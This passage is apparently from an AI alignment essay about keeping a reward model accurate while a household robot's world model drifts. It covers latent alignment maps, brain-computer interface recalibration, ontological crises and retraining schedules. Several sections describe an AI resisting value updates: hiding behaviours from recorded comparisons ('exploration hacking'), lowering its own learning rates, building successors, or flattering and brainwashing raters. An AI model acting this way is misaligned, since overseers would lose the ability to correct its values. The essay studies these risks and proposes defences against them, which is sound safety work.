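with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying (0.37, 1.37) by Q returns (1, 1), and the old head again scores A at 2.0. Since (zQ)w equals z(Qw), the makers could instead leave z alone and replace the head by Qw. With w = (2, 0), that gives (1.73, 1.00), the rotated head that restored every score.

Real latents may also shift and stretch. *Neuronal tuning to threat exposure remains stable in the mouse prefrontal cortex* handles this by centring each day's neural activity on zero and scaling it before finding Q, and then applies Q to the full recordings. The robot's makers would have to store the centre and scale too, so that the old head received inputs in the range it was trained on.

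The anchors determine the map only in directions where they vary. A robot with 1,000 latents needs at least 1,000 suitably different recordings, and more if the latents are noisy. A singular value near zero in S means that the anchors barely constrain how to map that direction, so its mapping in Q depends on noise or on the software. If the robot has a new latent for telephone fraud, which has the same value in every year-one recording, its singular value after centring will be zero. The program that computes Q might map that latent to an unused direction or to one that the head reads.

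A good fit can also hide a split concept. Suppose the single comfort latent has become two, and the makers allow the map to rescale as well as rotate. The best match is then half of "looks comfortable" plus half of "is comfortable". It reproduces every old anchor exactly, and it gives the sedated man a score of 1, but only because the formula is symmetric. If the world model has merged two old situations, neither a map nor a new head can separate them.

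The makers should fit each new map directly to the year-one latents instead of chaining yearly maps. If each yearly map kept 98% of what the head reads, a chain of 30 would keep only about 55%. Biondi and colleagues make the same criticism of a method that learns a map for each update, because linking distant versions requires several maps in a row. In their bird experiment, that method passed the compatibility test for only 10% of pairs after 30 updates.

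### Repairs to brain-computer interfaces

People with paralysis can move a cursor through electrodes implanted in the brain. A program called a decoder turns the activity of nearby neurons into movement. The electrodes shift slightly and neurons fall silent, so within days or even hours the decoder receives partly different signals and can fail, as *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* explains. Users can recalibrate the decoder with new labelled data, but this interrupts normal use. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* notes that many interfaces need recalibration every day.

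Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, instead reduced the electrode signals to a few shared patterns and rotated the current patterns to match the originals. Their method aligns the patterns using electrodes whose relationship to them has stayed roughly the same, so it does not need to know where the user is trying to move the cursor. They tested it on monkeys controlling a cursor in real time. After severe, abrupt changes were introduced in the recordings, the monkeys regained proficient control, across multiple days. The method could do better than recalibration with labels, and it worked even when the neural activity contained little information about the cursor's direction.

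Most such methods treat each moment separately. In *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025) also use the way activity patterns follow one another. The robot's makers could do something similar with its world model. A correct map should turn today's predictor into something close to the year-one predictor, at least in situations the robot already understood in year one. If it doesn't, the match between the anchors may be a coincidence, or the world model may have changed in a way that no rotation can undo.

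Evidence from people covers a longer period. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) recorded from two participants over 1,106 and 871 days while the participants imagined reaching from a centre point towards targets. They aligned the main patterns of activity between every pair of days and found that these patterns stayed stable for years. Single neurons can change a great deal while the population keeps patterns that an alignment can match, so this result need not conflict with the rapid drift in the parietal cortex of mice. As in the mouse experiments, the participants repeated one task.

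Matching is easier in the robot than in a brain. A person never imagines the same movement exactly the same way twice, so researchers have to match trials or average them. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles*, for example, aligns sessions by the average activity for each type of gesture. This requires knowing which gesture the participant was attempting. The robot's makers can run the same recording through both encoders and get an exact pair without any labels.

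In other ways the robot's case is harder. Someone using a cursor can see it go wrong and adjust, but nobody sees the robot's reward reading. Much of the change in these interfaces comes from the electrodes, and the task stays the same while the method repairs the decoder. These results, and those from artificial networks in which a fitted map restored old probes, are good evidence that a map can undo coordinate drift. But they do not test what happens when a learner reorganises its concepts.

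A reading might also correct itself without stored anchors. In 2022, Michael Rule and Timothy O'Leary used simulations to show how a neuron might keep reading a drifting population with no outside error signal. Suppose ten latents all represent comfort and the head gives each a weight of 0.2, so that a comfortable man scores 2. If one latent stops representing comfort, the score falls to 1.8, but the other nine still identify the right situations. The head can use its own output as a label, strengthening its connections to whichever latents are now active when the score is high. It also rescales itself to its usual level of activity to stop the scores from shrinking. In the simulations, this kind of learning compensated for gradual changes by using redundancy in the population.

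This could help the robot between tests against the anchors. It would fail if many latents changed at once, because the head would then train on its own errors. If most of the ten latents had come to represent appearance, it also could not distinguish "looks comfortable" from "is comfortable", and would gradually make the other latents match the majority.

### Fixing a desire in place

Byrnes's 2023 plan is to edit an AGI's value function in favour of "human flourishing", which does not depend on a reward head that stays accurate. The programmers might find the latents that represent the concept by recording which ones are active when people in videos talk about flourishing. They would then have to check that these latents represent flourishing itself, rather than someone saying the words. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* adds a realistic way to make the desire last. The programmers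 would let other desires keep changing, but alter the learning algorithm so that this one could never fade and no other could become comparably strong.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar plan in 2022. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to sit in separate learned structures, which would let programmers edit only the desires, whereas Wentworth expects a single structure that contains both.

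One alignment researcher has assessed Byrnes's plan more favourably than Byrnes himself has. The plan uses the AGI's understanding of people to define the goal, so nobody has to write that goal in code. It also requires little beyond a design that developers might choose anyway. The researcher thinks developers could pause training once the system understands people reasonably well but cannot yet escape, and had found no compelling argument that the plan would fail. But the researcher claims only a loose initial alignment, and leaves open whether it would last in a system that keeps learning and modifying itself.

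That open question is the problem with the household robot. A rule that keeps a concept's value from fading preserves a number in the value function. But like the weights of the old reward head, that number multiplies latents that can change, so the makers would also need an anchor penalty or a translation map.

Byrnes had a similar worry by December 2025. In *My AGI safety research*, he writes that he really doesn't like how plans of this type clash with continuous learning, changing circumstances and concept extrapolation. He is also unnerved that the resulting motivation would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. The alternative, giving an AGI humanlike social drives, seems to him to have severe problems too. He is still confused enough about concept extrapolation to doubt parts of what he wrote that year.

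The AGI itself might help preserve the desire. Byrnes expects that, by default, an agent with plans for the distant future will resist changes to what it wants. He compares such an agent to someone years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament, who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. An AGI that wanted people to flourish might therefore monitor its own learning and update its concept of flourishing carefully. But if the programmers had fixed the wrong concept in place, the AGI would defend that one just as carefully. Byrnes does not think this resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires and describe them as getting wiser.

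Researchers disagree about how bad a failure would be. Some expect an AGI with a muddled idea of flourishing to make philosophical mistakes, or to produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Others expect it to scheme against people and wipe them out. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more blatant failures because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good would stop making sense under a better understanding of the world. He admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

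### Carrying values from one world model to another

If an AGI replaced its concepts entirely, it would need some rule for deciding what its old desires meant in terms of the new ones. Peter de Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of states and things an agent uses to describe the world. He suggested looking for maps between old and new states that make the old and new world models predict the results of actions as similarly as possible. The maps can be probabilistic, so a new state's utility is the average utility of the old states it maps to.

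For example, suppose the robot's old model has two states, comfortable (score 2) and uncomfortable (score 0). A comfortable man has a 90% chance of being comfortable an hour later, and an uncomfortable man has a 10% chance. The new model keeps those states and chances but adds a third state, sedated, in which the man looks comfortable but his hip hurts. When the drug wears off, he becomes uncomfortable.

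Suppose first that the drug is short-acting, with a 50% chance of still working an hour later. If "sedated" maps to "comfortable", the old model predicts a 90% chance of comfort in an hour, while the new model, read through the map, predicts 50%. If "sedated" maps to "uncomfortable", the old model predicts 10% and the new model 0%. The second match is closer, so sedation scores 0, which is probably what the raters would have wanted.

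If the drug lasts longer, with a 90% chance of still working an hour later, mapping "sedated" to "comfortable" reproduces the old predictions exactly. Sedation therefore scores 2, even though the man's hip hurts as much as before. The method classes his state by how long it lasts because nothing else in the predictions separated it from comfort. A richer old model might have included his complaints the next morning, which would have improved the match, but no amount of such detail would show which predictions mattered to the raters.

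A translation can therefore fit perfectly without preserving what people meant. More labels would help to choose between translations, but the makers would then have to collect human judgements again.

### Whether good world models converge

Concept change would be a smaller problem if all good world models ended up with similar concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) call a strong form of this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that as neural networks become more capable, their representations of the world become more alike because they are all modelling the same reality. Researchers who study "natural abstractions" similarly hope that some concepts would be useful to almost any capable learner.

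Brains provide some evidence of shared structure. *From monkeys to humans* (2023) compared activity in the motor cortex of three monkeys. In its example, two monkeys' activity followed well-separated, roughly parallel paths for reaches to eight targets, even before alignment. Aligning the activity made it similar enough to consider training a decoder on a monkey and transferring it to a person with paralysis. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* also describes decoding across individual rats. But these animals have similar bodies and brains that evolution shaped in similar ways, and the researchers compared them on movement. Representations of an abstract concept such as fraud might be less similar across individuals.

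Convergence would help translation more than it would help a movement penalty. A map could connect two models that had identical concepts in completely different coordinates, as the monkeys do with different neurons. But a penalty that tied the robot to its year-one latents might keep it from reaching the concepts that better models agree on. Convergence also would not settle how to score the sedated man, because a mature world model would contain both halves of the split concept.

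Byrnes objects that an agent cannot decide whether a new technology is good without imagining the world after people adopt it, and that the natural concepts for describing that world may differ from today's. Suppose a company offers an implant that removes pain and slowly changes what its users care about. To judge it, the household robot would have to imagine a society in which most old people have one, where "comfortable" may no longer be a useful way to sort people. Even if all of today's models had the same concept of comfort, the robot might still be unable to judge the implant. Byrnes tried to raise this point with Wentworth in 2022, but says they partly talked past each other and did not resolve it.

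## Retraining the reward model as the world model learns

Holding latents fixed or translating them back preserves, at best, what the reward head learned from raters in year one. Neither method gives the household robot any information about what people think of sedation or telephone fraud. The makers have to go back to the raters for that and keep retraining the head as the world model changes.

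If the latents have only rotated, the year-one choices are still correct, and the makers can repair the head by re-encoding the recordings behind those choices. If a concept has split, the makers also need new choices from the raters.

### The procedure

A full round of retraining has seven steps.

1. Store the raw recording behind every choice, as the accuracy test already requires. Without it, the choice is useless once the encoder has changed.
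2. When the world model has changed, run all the stored recordings through the current encoder. If the makers mixed old latents with new ones, the head would have to fit two coordinate systems at once.
3. Train several heads on the re-encoded comparisons, each from different random starting weights. A single head would give no sign of which questions the old choices leave open.
4. Ask raters to compare behaviours on which the heads disagree, and train on the answers. Without this step, the reward for anything new depends on accidents of training.
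5. Check the result with the four accuracy scores, on comparisons that no head has trained on. Otherwise one careless batch of labels could go straight into the robot's reward.
6. Recompute the rewards in the robot's stored experience with the new head. Otherwise the value function goes on learning from the old head's mistakes.
7. Let the value function relearn from the recomputed rewards before the robot acts on them. Otherwise the robot chooses plans using a mixture of old and new values.

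For step 4, suppose three heads give the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) to looking comfortable and being comfortable. On an old comparison, between (1, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), each head gives a probability of 0.77 that a rater prefers the more comfortable man, so asking again would add little information. The makers should instead ask about the choice between another dose of sedative, (1, 0), and an hour spent rearranging cushions, (0.6, 0.6), because the heads disagree on it, giving the sedative probabilities of 0.69, 0.45 and 0.23.

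In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues chose questions this way when they trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They trained three reward models, each on a random resample of the choices people had made so far. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call the method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

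Step 3 needs random starting weights as well as resampling, because heads that start from zero weights will all end up at (1, 1), whichever old comparisons they train on. Even with random starting weights, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the heads share. If the training procedure shrinks unused weights to zero, every head will give fraud zero weight, so the heads won't disagree about it. The robot's makers should therefore include some pairs chosen at random.

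### Recomputing old rewards

Many agents learn from stored experience as well as new experience, because this lets them learn more from each event. Each stored reward was computed by the reward model the agent had at the time, so it can be out of date. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recomputes every stored reward each time the reward model changes. This improved performance considerably on a simulated four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons.

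After the 30-degree rotation, the robot's old head gave the comfortable, smiling man 0.73, and the repaired head gives him 2.0. If four-fifths of the stored examples still carry the old score, the value function will settle near 0.98 for that situation (assuming no further reward follows). The robot would then still undervalue the man's comfort by about half, even with the head repaired.

Lee and colleagues' reward model took as input the simulator's states and actions, whose meaning never changed. The robot's world model does change, so the robot's makers must re-encode the stored recordings before scoring them. If the reward also depended on plans the robot was considering, they would need a log of each plan's actions to simulate it again with the current world model. An agent that learns only in imagination, as Dreamer does, gets new scores automatically, but its value function still starts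 out fitted to the old ones.

Refitting can also disturb the value function even when the new head is good. Refitting may add a constant to every score, which no comparison would reveal. With a discount of 0.99, an extra 0.1 at every step eventually adds 10 to the value of every situation. Partway through relearning, the situations that the value function has already revisited will look up to 10 points better than the rest, and the robot will favour plans that lead to them for no good reason.

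Christiano and colleagues prevented such shifts by rescaling the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The robot's makers should calculate the mean and spread on a fixed anchor set, not on the robot's latest experience. If they set each month's average reward to zero, a month in which the man was miserable would get the same average reward as a good one.

### How often to retrain

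The makers could re-encode the old choices and refit the head on them every night, since this needs no new labels. Coordinate drift would then leave the head wrong for about a day at most. Collecting new labels takes more work, and the makers can do it at fixed intervals, after a failed test, or continuously.

The table compares these schedules assuming two concept changes a year, at unpredictable times. Before a change, the head gets 88% of fresh comparisons right. A large change lowers this to 70% and a small one to 85%, and 300 new comparisons are enough to repair either drop. The head is tested on 50 fresh comparisons a week and fails if it gets 13 or more wrong. Without a concept change, it would fail by chance about once in three and a half years. The table leaves out the day or so it takes to collect a batch.

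| Schedule | New comparisons a year | Average days until repair, large change | Average days until repair, small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 every three months | 1,200 | 46 | 46 |
| 300 every month | 3,600 | 15 | 15 |
| Weekly test of 50, then 300 if it fails | About 3,300 | 5 to 6 | About 230 |
| 10 every day | 3,650 | 30, improving throughout | 30, improving throughout |

The figure of 3,300 assumes that both changes are large. The weekly test detects large changes fastest but rarely detects small ones; a three-point drop makes it fail in only 3% of weeks. A small drop in average accuracy can still be serious, for example if it comes from a few cases in which the man needs help.

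Daily labelling takes a month to collect 300 comparisons. If the error shrinks steadily over that month, the total harm is about the same as 15 days of the full error, which is the same as with monthly batches. The value function can follow daily labelling's small steps more easily, but there is no natural point at which to stop and check the head before the robot uses it.

The makers would probably do best to run the weekly test and also retrain every three months, whatever the result. That takes about 4,500 comparisons a year, which is only 37 hours of a rater's time if half a minute per comparison is long enough to judge what the robot did.

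Christiano and colleagues instead asked for fewer labels as training went on. By the end of a 50-million-frame Atari run, the rate had fallen to about an eleventh of its starting value. That schedule suits a game whose rules never change, but it may not suit the robot, which could meet a new kind of situation as easily in its tenth year as in its second.

### Experiments with updated reward models

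Christiano and colleagues also compared labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the beginning. Here a program gave the labels, using the true score. The early labels alone worked poorly. On the video game Pong, they sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies. The agent had reached situations that the early clips did not contain, and its reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

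Newer studies of language models support this. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They compared a reward model trained once, one retrained from scratch after every 25,600 choices, and one adjusted after every 64. Their best method combined the small adjustments with questions chosen where the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched one-off training on 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

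Earlier methods that updated continuously improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every learning signal. A continuously updated system can therefore depend on details that are hard to guess in advance.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting choices, retraining the reward model and using it to retrain a small language model. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters, which let them measure the trained model's true score. After one round, models that had moved far from their original behaviour had negative true scores, but after four rounds, models that had moved equally far still scored above zero. The gains flattened after the third round, and models still exploited some of the reward model's errors after the fourth.

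Training on the choices from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels in their Atari experiments, so that new labels would have enough influence. The robot's makers should drop comparisons that reflect wishes the man has since changed, but they should probably keep the rest and give recent choices more weight. They may have no comparisons about the stairs except those from year one.

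Wolf and colleagues found that models did best when they started each round from their original state. Their most worrying result is that models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an early reward model, even though later reward models were better. This supports the rule that the robot should not act on a head until the makers have checked it.

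Resetting is harder for the robot than for a language model. The robot's makers could restore the year-one value function, but that function takes year-one latents as input. They would have to train a new one on re-encoded experience while keeping the robot's world model, which contains everything it has learned about the man.

Theory gives some reason for optimism. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that what an agent can learn from one-off choices depends on which behaviours they cover. A theorem in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a model that requests one new comparison per round and is refitted on all of them. Its total shortfall from the best possible behaviour grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round should be about a tenth as large after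 10,000 rounds as after 100. But the theorem assumes that every question is drawn from the same distribution, and the robot's questions change as the man ages and the robot learns.

None of these experiments used a reward model that took the changing agent's own latents as input. Christiano and colleagues' Atari reward model took screen images, and the language-model studies used a separate network for the reward model. The experiments show that fresh labels help when an agent's behaviour changes. The best evidence that a reward head can also adapt to a changing encoder is still DreamerV3, where a game supplies the true reward.

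The tasks were also short and easy to judge, whereas nobody can judge five years of care from a clip. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared clips lasting one or two seconds, usually took three to five seconds to answer, and played each Atari game for five minutes beforehand. Lee and colleagues used 50 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which anyone can recognise.

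### Situations that raters do not understand

The robot's heads disagree most where its world model has drawn a distinction that didn't matter before, and raters may never have heard of that distinction. Suppose the robot has learned that a slight change in the man's walk comes a few days before an infection. It could call the doctor now, which annoys him, or let him rest. A rater who watches recordings of both options sees a man walking normally and a robot that either bothers him or leaves him alone.

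Even the simple Atari clips may have been hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level of Q*bert when trained on human labels, and they suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. Their raters could click "can't tell", and the system then discarded the comparison. This keeps bad guesses out of the training data, but in the robot it would also remove many of the comparisons that step 4 picked out because the heads needed them.

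If raters guess from appearances instead, retraining teaches the robot to do the same. In the choice between the sedative, which scores a, and the cushions, which score 1.2, the best-fitting head has

a = 1.2 + ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of raters who choose the sedative. Suppose raters see only the man's peaceful face, and 70% choose the sedative. Then a is about 2.05, and the head gives almost all its weight to looking comfortable. If the makers tell the raters that his hip hurts, and only 30% choose the sedative, a is about 0.35.

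Collecting more labels from uninformed raters makes this worse. With 50 comparisons, the estimate of 2.05 has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so the makers might still doubt it. With 5,000, the margin is ±0.06. By then the heads' estimates also agree, and the question will no longer come up in step 4.

The makers could wait and show raters what happened later, including what the man said about his hip the next morning. This would settle the question of sedation, but a robot rewarded for what the man says the next day could talk him into believing that he slept well. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AGI motivated by immediate approval becomes a flatterer, and that one motivated by eventual approval has a reason to brainwash people.

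Byrnes's example of something raters can't judge is a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. An AGI that wanted people to like its plan would make the plan convincing, whether or not it would work. People who study the problem full-time already disagree about which plans would work, so some of them must be convinced by plans that wouldn't.

### Whether to keep updating

Since some labels will be wrong, the makers might consider stopping once the head seems good. Byrnes calls the choice between continuing and stopping "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". If the AGI keeps learning from labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what people intended, and it will learn the labels instead. If it stops, it is left with lessons that no longer mean what they once did. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*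 uses "goal misgeneralization" to mean desires going wrong for lack of updates, as the counterpart of specification gaming.

Byrnes sees the same difficulty in values themselves. If programmers permanently fix a value such as "torture is bad", they rule out moral progress and build a system that may fail when the AGI's concepts change. If they fix nothing, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after decades of new technology and new ideas. He admits that he has repeatedly rejected one plan because it updates too much and the next because it updates too little. He now thinks both problems are unavoidable, because they would apply to humanity's future even if AGI were impossible.

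He leans towards continued updating, but he also hopes to postpone part of the problem. The AGI he currently favours would study the dangers of superintelligence and advise people about them, without acting on its own. It would do this while the world was still fairly familiar, so its labels would have less time to go out of date. He concedes that this would not prevent all changes in its concepts, since an AGI could change them drastically just by thinking hard about philosophy.

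Continued updating looks like the better choice for the household robot too. If the makers stop, the reward gets further out of date as the robot learns, even about things that any rater could have judged correctly. If they continue, the remaining errors are the raters' own. These may be serious, but the makers can reduce them by giving raters more information.

Byrnes also hopes that the AGI will use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. Otherwise, small steps can add up to a change that no one intended. Suppose raters watch months of recordings in which the old man is quiet and slightly over-sedated. They may come to see this as normal, and each round of retraining will then copy their new standard into the reward.

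*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a larger version of this problem as a debate between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist fears that an AGI that respects social norms but also wants a certain outcome will gradually shift the norms until they allow it. The optimist replies that an AGI that cared about norms would notice what it was doing and object. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan ahead. The pessimist answers that the AGI's concern for the future might not outweigh what it wants now. Byrnes concludes that the problem is probably solvable in principle if programmers can get the strengths of the different drives right, but nobody knows what those strengths should be.

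### An agent that avoids updates

An AGI with enough foresight to protect its values can also protect bad ones. Suppose the robot's current head gives the sedative 2.0 and the cushions 1.2, and the robot expects the next round of retraining to lower the sedative's score to 0.35. It would then spend an hour a day on cushions. By its current values, that would lose 0.8 points a day, or 292 points a year. A robot that plans a year ahead would go to considerable trouble to prevent an update that the man badly needs.

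The robot might not have to tamper with anything. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids situations that would change what it wants, as Byrnes does by never trying cigarettes. The robot could avoid offering cushions while the cameras are recording, so that raters never compare cushions with the sedative. Other researchers call this "exploration hacking", but Byrnes finds that name too negative because the behaviour can also preserve good desires.

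An AGI would also have options that people lack, because editing code is much easier than brain surgery. Byrnes suggests that it might lower its own learning rates, build a successor with different update rules, or give itself a way to inspect and reverse each update. An AGI with no aims for the future would have less reason to resist updates, but Byrnes thinks it would be too ineffective to count as AGI.

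The makers can make avoidance harder by staging situations for comparison instead of relying on whatever the robot happens to do, looking for kinds of situation that have disappeared from its recordings, and running the retraining on computers it can't access. These precautions limit the robot's ability to resist an update, but they don't remove its reason to object.

If an AGI starts protecting its desires before raters have corrected them, it will protect the mistakes. Byrnes warns that the desires it has by then may depend on accidents such as the order of its experiences or the random numbers used in training. If it starts later, it may protect the corrections, as he hopes. But an AGI that keeps learning will keep forming new concepts after that point and will need people's judgements about them, so it would have to guard its old values while letting people teach it new ones.

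## Reading reward from an interface that does not change

The reward head needs endless retraining because its input changes whenever the robot learns. The makers could instead give the reward model a stable interface, which is an input whose format and meaning stay the same while the world model changes. A camera image qualifies, because a bright pixel stands for the same brightness in year five as in year one. The brain's hardwired detectors also have inputs of this kind.

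The table lists four candidates. In each case a fixed reader turns the interface into a reward.

| Interface | How the reader gets a reward from it | What must stay accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A reward model scores camera images, or images that the world model generates for a plan | The generated images |
| Ordinary language | The robot describes a situation or plan, and a separate model scores the words | The description |
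| A frozen encoder | A network that nobody updates turns images into its own latents, and a reward head scores those | For plans, the prediction of those latents |
| Similarities to examples | A reward head scores how closely the robot's latents resemble its latents for stored recordings | The relations between situations |

### Turning plans into images

While the robot is acting, a reward model R can score the camera image directly. A plan has no camera images yet, so a decoder D turns each predicted latent z into an image, and the plan's score is the sum of R(D(z)) over the plan's predicted latents. People can look at the same images and judge the plan before the robot tries it.

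*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method built around such judgements. It first trains a model that can generate behaviour. It then searches that model for clips that several reward models disagree on, that have very high or very low predicted reward, or that are unlike anything labelled so far. The user labels each moment good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models train on the labels, and the search starts again. With such a method, the household robot could learn, without anyone falling, that people object to a fall on the stairs.

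The clips with the highest predicted reward show where the reward model's predictions are too high, which planning would otherwise exploit. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal up and to the right of its starting point. The early reward model also gave high scores to positions beyond the goal. ReQueST generated positions in that far corner, the user labelled them neutral, and the error went away. When the agent later started next to a trap, it avoided the trap every time. Agents trained only on labels of real behaviour had never seen the trap, and they entered it 75% of the time. However, a computer program played the user in all of these experiments. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than labelling real examples in this task and in one with handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse. It did do better in a car-racing game, where the conditions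 always matched.

In the car-racing game, people labeled what they saw in images, but the reward model's input was the latents behind those images. This was safe because the encoder had finished learning. Reddy and colleagues suggest training the generating model continually in future work, which would expose their reward model to drift.

A later version computed reward from the images themselves. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. People spent another ten hours drawing curves to show how good each moment of some generated clips was, and a reward model learned to reproduce the curves from single frames. To act, the agent used the world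 model to predict the frames that would follow from each of 128 random plans, scored them with the reward model, and carried out the first half of the best plan.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a conventional agent, and the contractors caused all of its falls while exploring. The conventional agent, which learned from the game's true reward, ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling.

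Rahtz and colleagues trained their world model once. In a robot that keeps learning, the decoder has to keep up with the latents. If the latents turn by 30 degrees, an old decoder will produce wrong images from them, just as the old reward head produced wrong scores. But the makers can retrain the decoder without asking anyone for a judgement, because every camera frame shows what its output should have been. The retrained decoder amounts to

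D′(z′) = D(Q⁻¹z′),

which turns the latents back and produces the same image as before. The image gets the same reward, and nobody has had to estimate the rotation Q.

A decoder can have a low average error and still get the important part of an image wrong. Rahtz and colleagues' frames were 96 by 72 pixels, or 6,912 in all. A man's face across the room might cover 36 of them, about 0.5%. If the decoder always drew a relaxed face, and the true brightness of those pixels differed by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error would rise by only 0.0002. The makers can look for such errors by scoring each real image twice, once directly and once after encoding and decoding it. A large gap between the two scores means that encoding and decoding lost something the reward depends on. This test also needs no human labels, but it covers only situations the robot has met.

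Scoring plans requires more care, because an agent can be rewarded for mistakes in its own predictions. Rahtz and colleagues' agent got 100 extra points when the predicted reward dropped from at least 0.7 to at most 0.1 within 15 steps. This drop was meant to show that the agent had eaten a nearby apple. If an apple faded out of a predicted video because of a decoder error, the plan would get the same 100 points.

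Even perfect images leave out some information. They would not show that the sedated man's hip hurts, because his face is relaxed. The makers could extend the predicted video to the next morning, when he complains about the pain, but longer predictions usually contain more errors.

### Describing plans in words

Language can express things that a picture can't. The robot could report that the man is lying still because of a sedative and that his hip hurts, and a separate reward model could score the report. If the robot's latents later rotated, the wording of the report could stay the same.

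Developers of language models already rely on this. One model can score another's answers even if their latents are completely different, because both use text, so the reward model can stay fixed while the other model learns. The reward model's accuracy may still fall, because the other model starts to write things that were not in the reward model's training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between the reward model's accuracy on the original answers and on the new ones the reward-model generalization gap. Drift does not cause this gap, because the words in the answers keep their meanings.

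*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the gap grows. A reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere becomes most accurate on the kinds of answer that were common in its training data. As the language model moves away from those answers, the reward model's scores keep rising while people's opinion of the answers stops improving or gets worse. Collecting more comparisons between the original kinds of answer would not fix this.

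Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that resemble the current model's answers. Each comparison's weight is

w = (p₁′/p₁) × (p₂′/p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the original model would write the two answers, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the current model's probabilities. If the current model is three times as likely to write each answer, the comparison counts nine times as much. This gave better summaries and chatbot answers than standard training, with no new labels. However, a few comparisons with very large weights can dominate the result, and no weighting can make up for a comparison that nobody collected. The robot's year-one data contains no sedated man, however the makers weight it.

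Sharing a language is also not always enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models by having them pick the best of 16 answers, and their benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were much less reliable at predicting how well 17 reward models worked for training a language model. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had started from a different model than the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of the reward models with the best benchmark scores often gave no improvement. A reader that chooses well between finished answers may therefore still work poorly for training.

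A more encouraging result comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a company preprint. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a frozen judge with 26 billion. The judge answers a fixed question, such as whether the final answer is correct, with a probability p. They corrected this probability with

r = σ(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b),

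where σ turns any number into a probability, and a and b come from 1,024 labelled answers by other models. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a judge that was 90% sure would give a reward of 0.75.

The trained model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached with rewards from the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. The judge's probabilities stayed about twice as close to the true success rates as probabilities read in the usual way from the same underlying model. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign that the trained model had learned to exploit the judge. But on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were.

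The test ran for only 100 training steps and used a judge about 15 times larger than the model it judged. The household robot would have the opposite problem, because its reader would not change after year one while the robot became more capable.

How a reader uses text may also affect how long it keeps working. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a critic that generates text with one that doesn't. The generative critic stayed reliable as the model in training changed, while the other got worse. On difficult competition problems, the generative critic's mean squared error was less than half the other's. Both critics estimated future reward and did not supply the reward itself, so the result only suggests that the same might hold for reward models.

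Some developers no longer use a separate reward model. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own reward model, judging text against written criteria. The format of the text is still fixed, but the network that reads it changes with training. If the household robot scored its own reports this way, its changing latents would affect the reward again.

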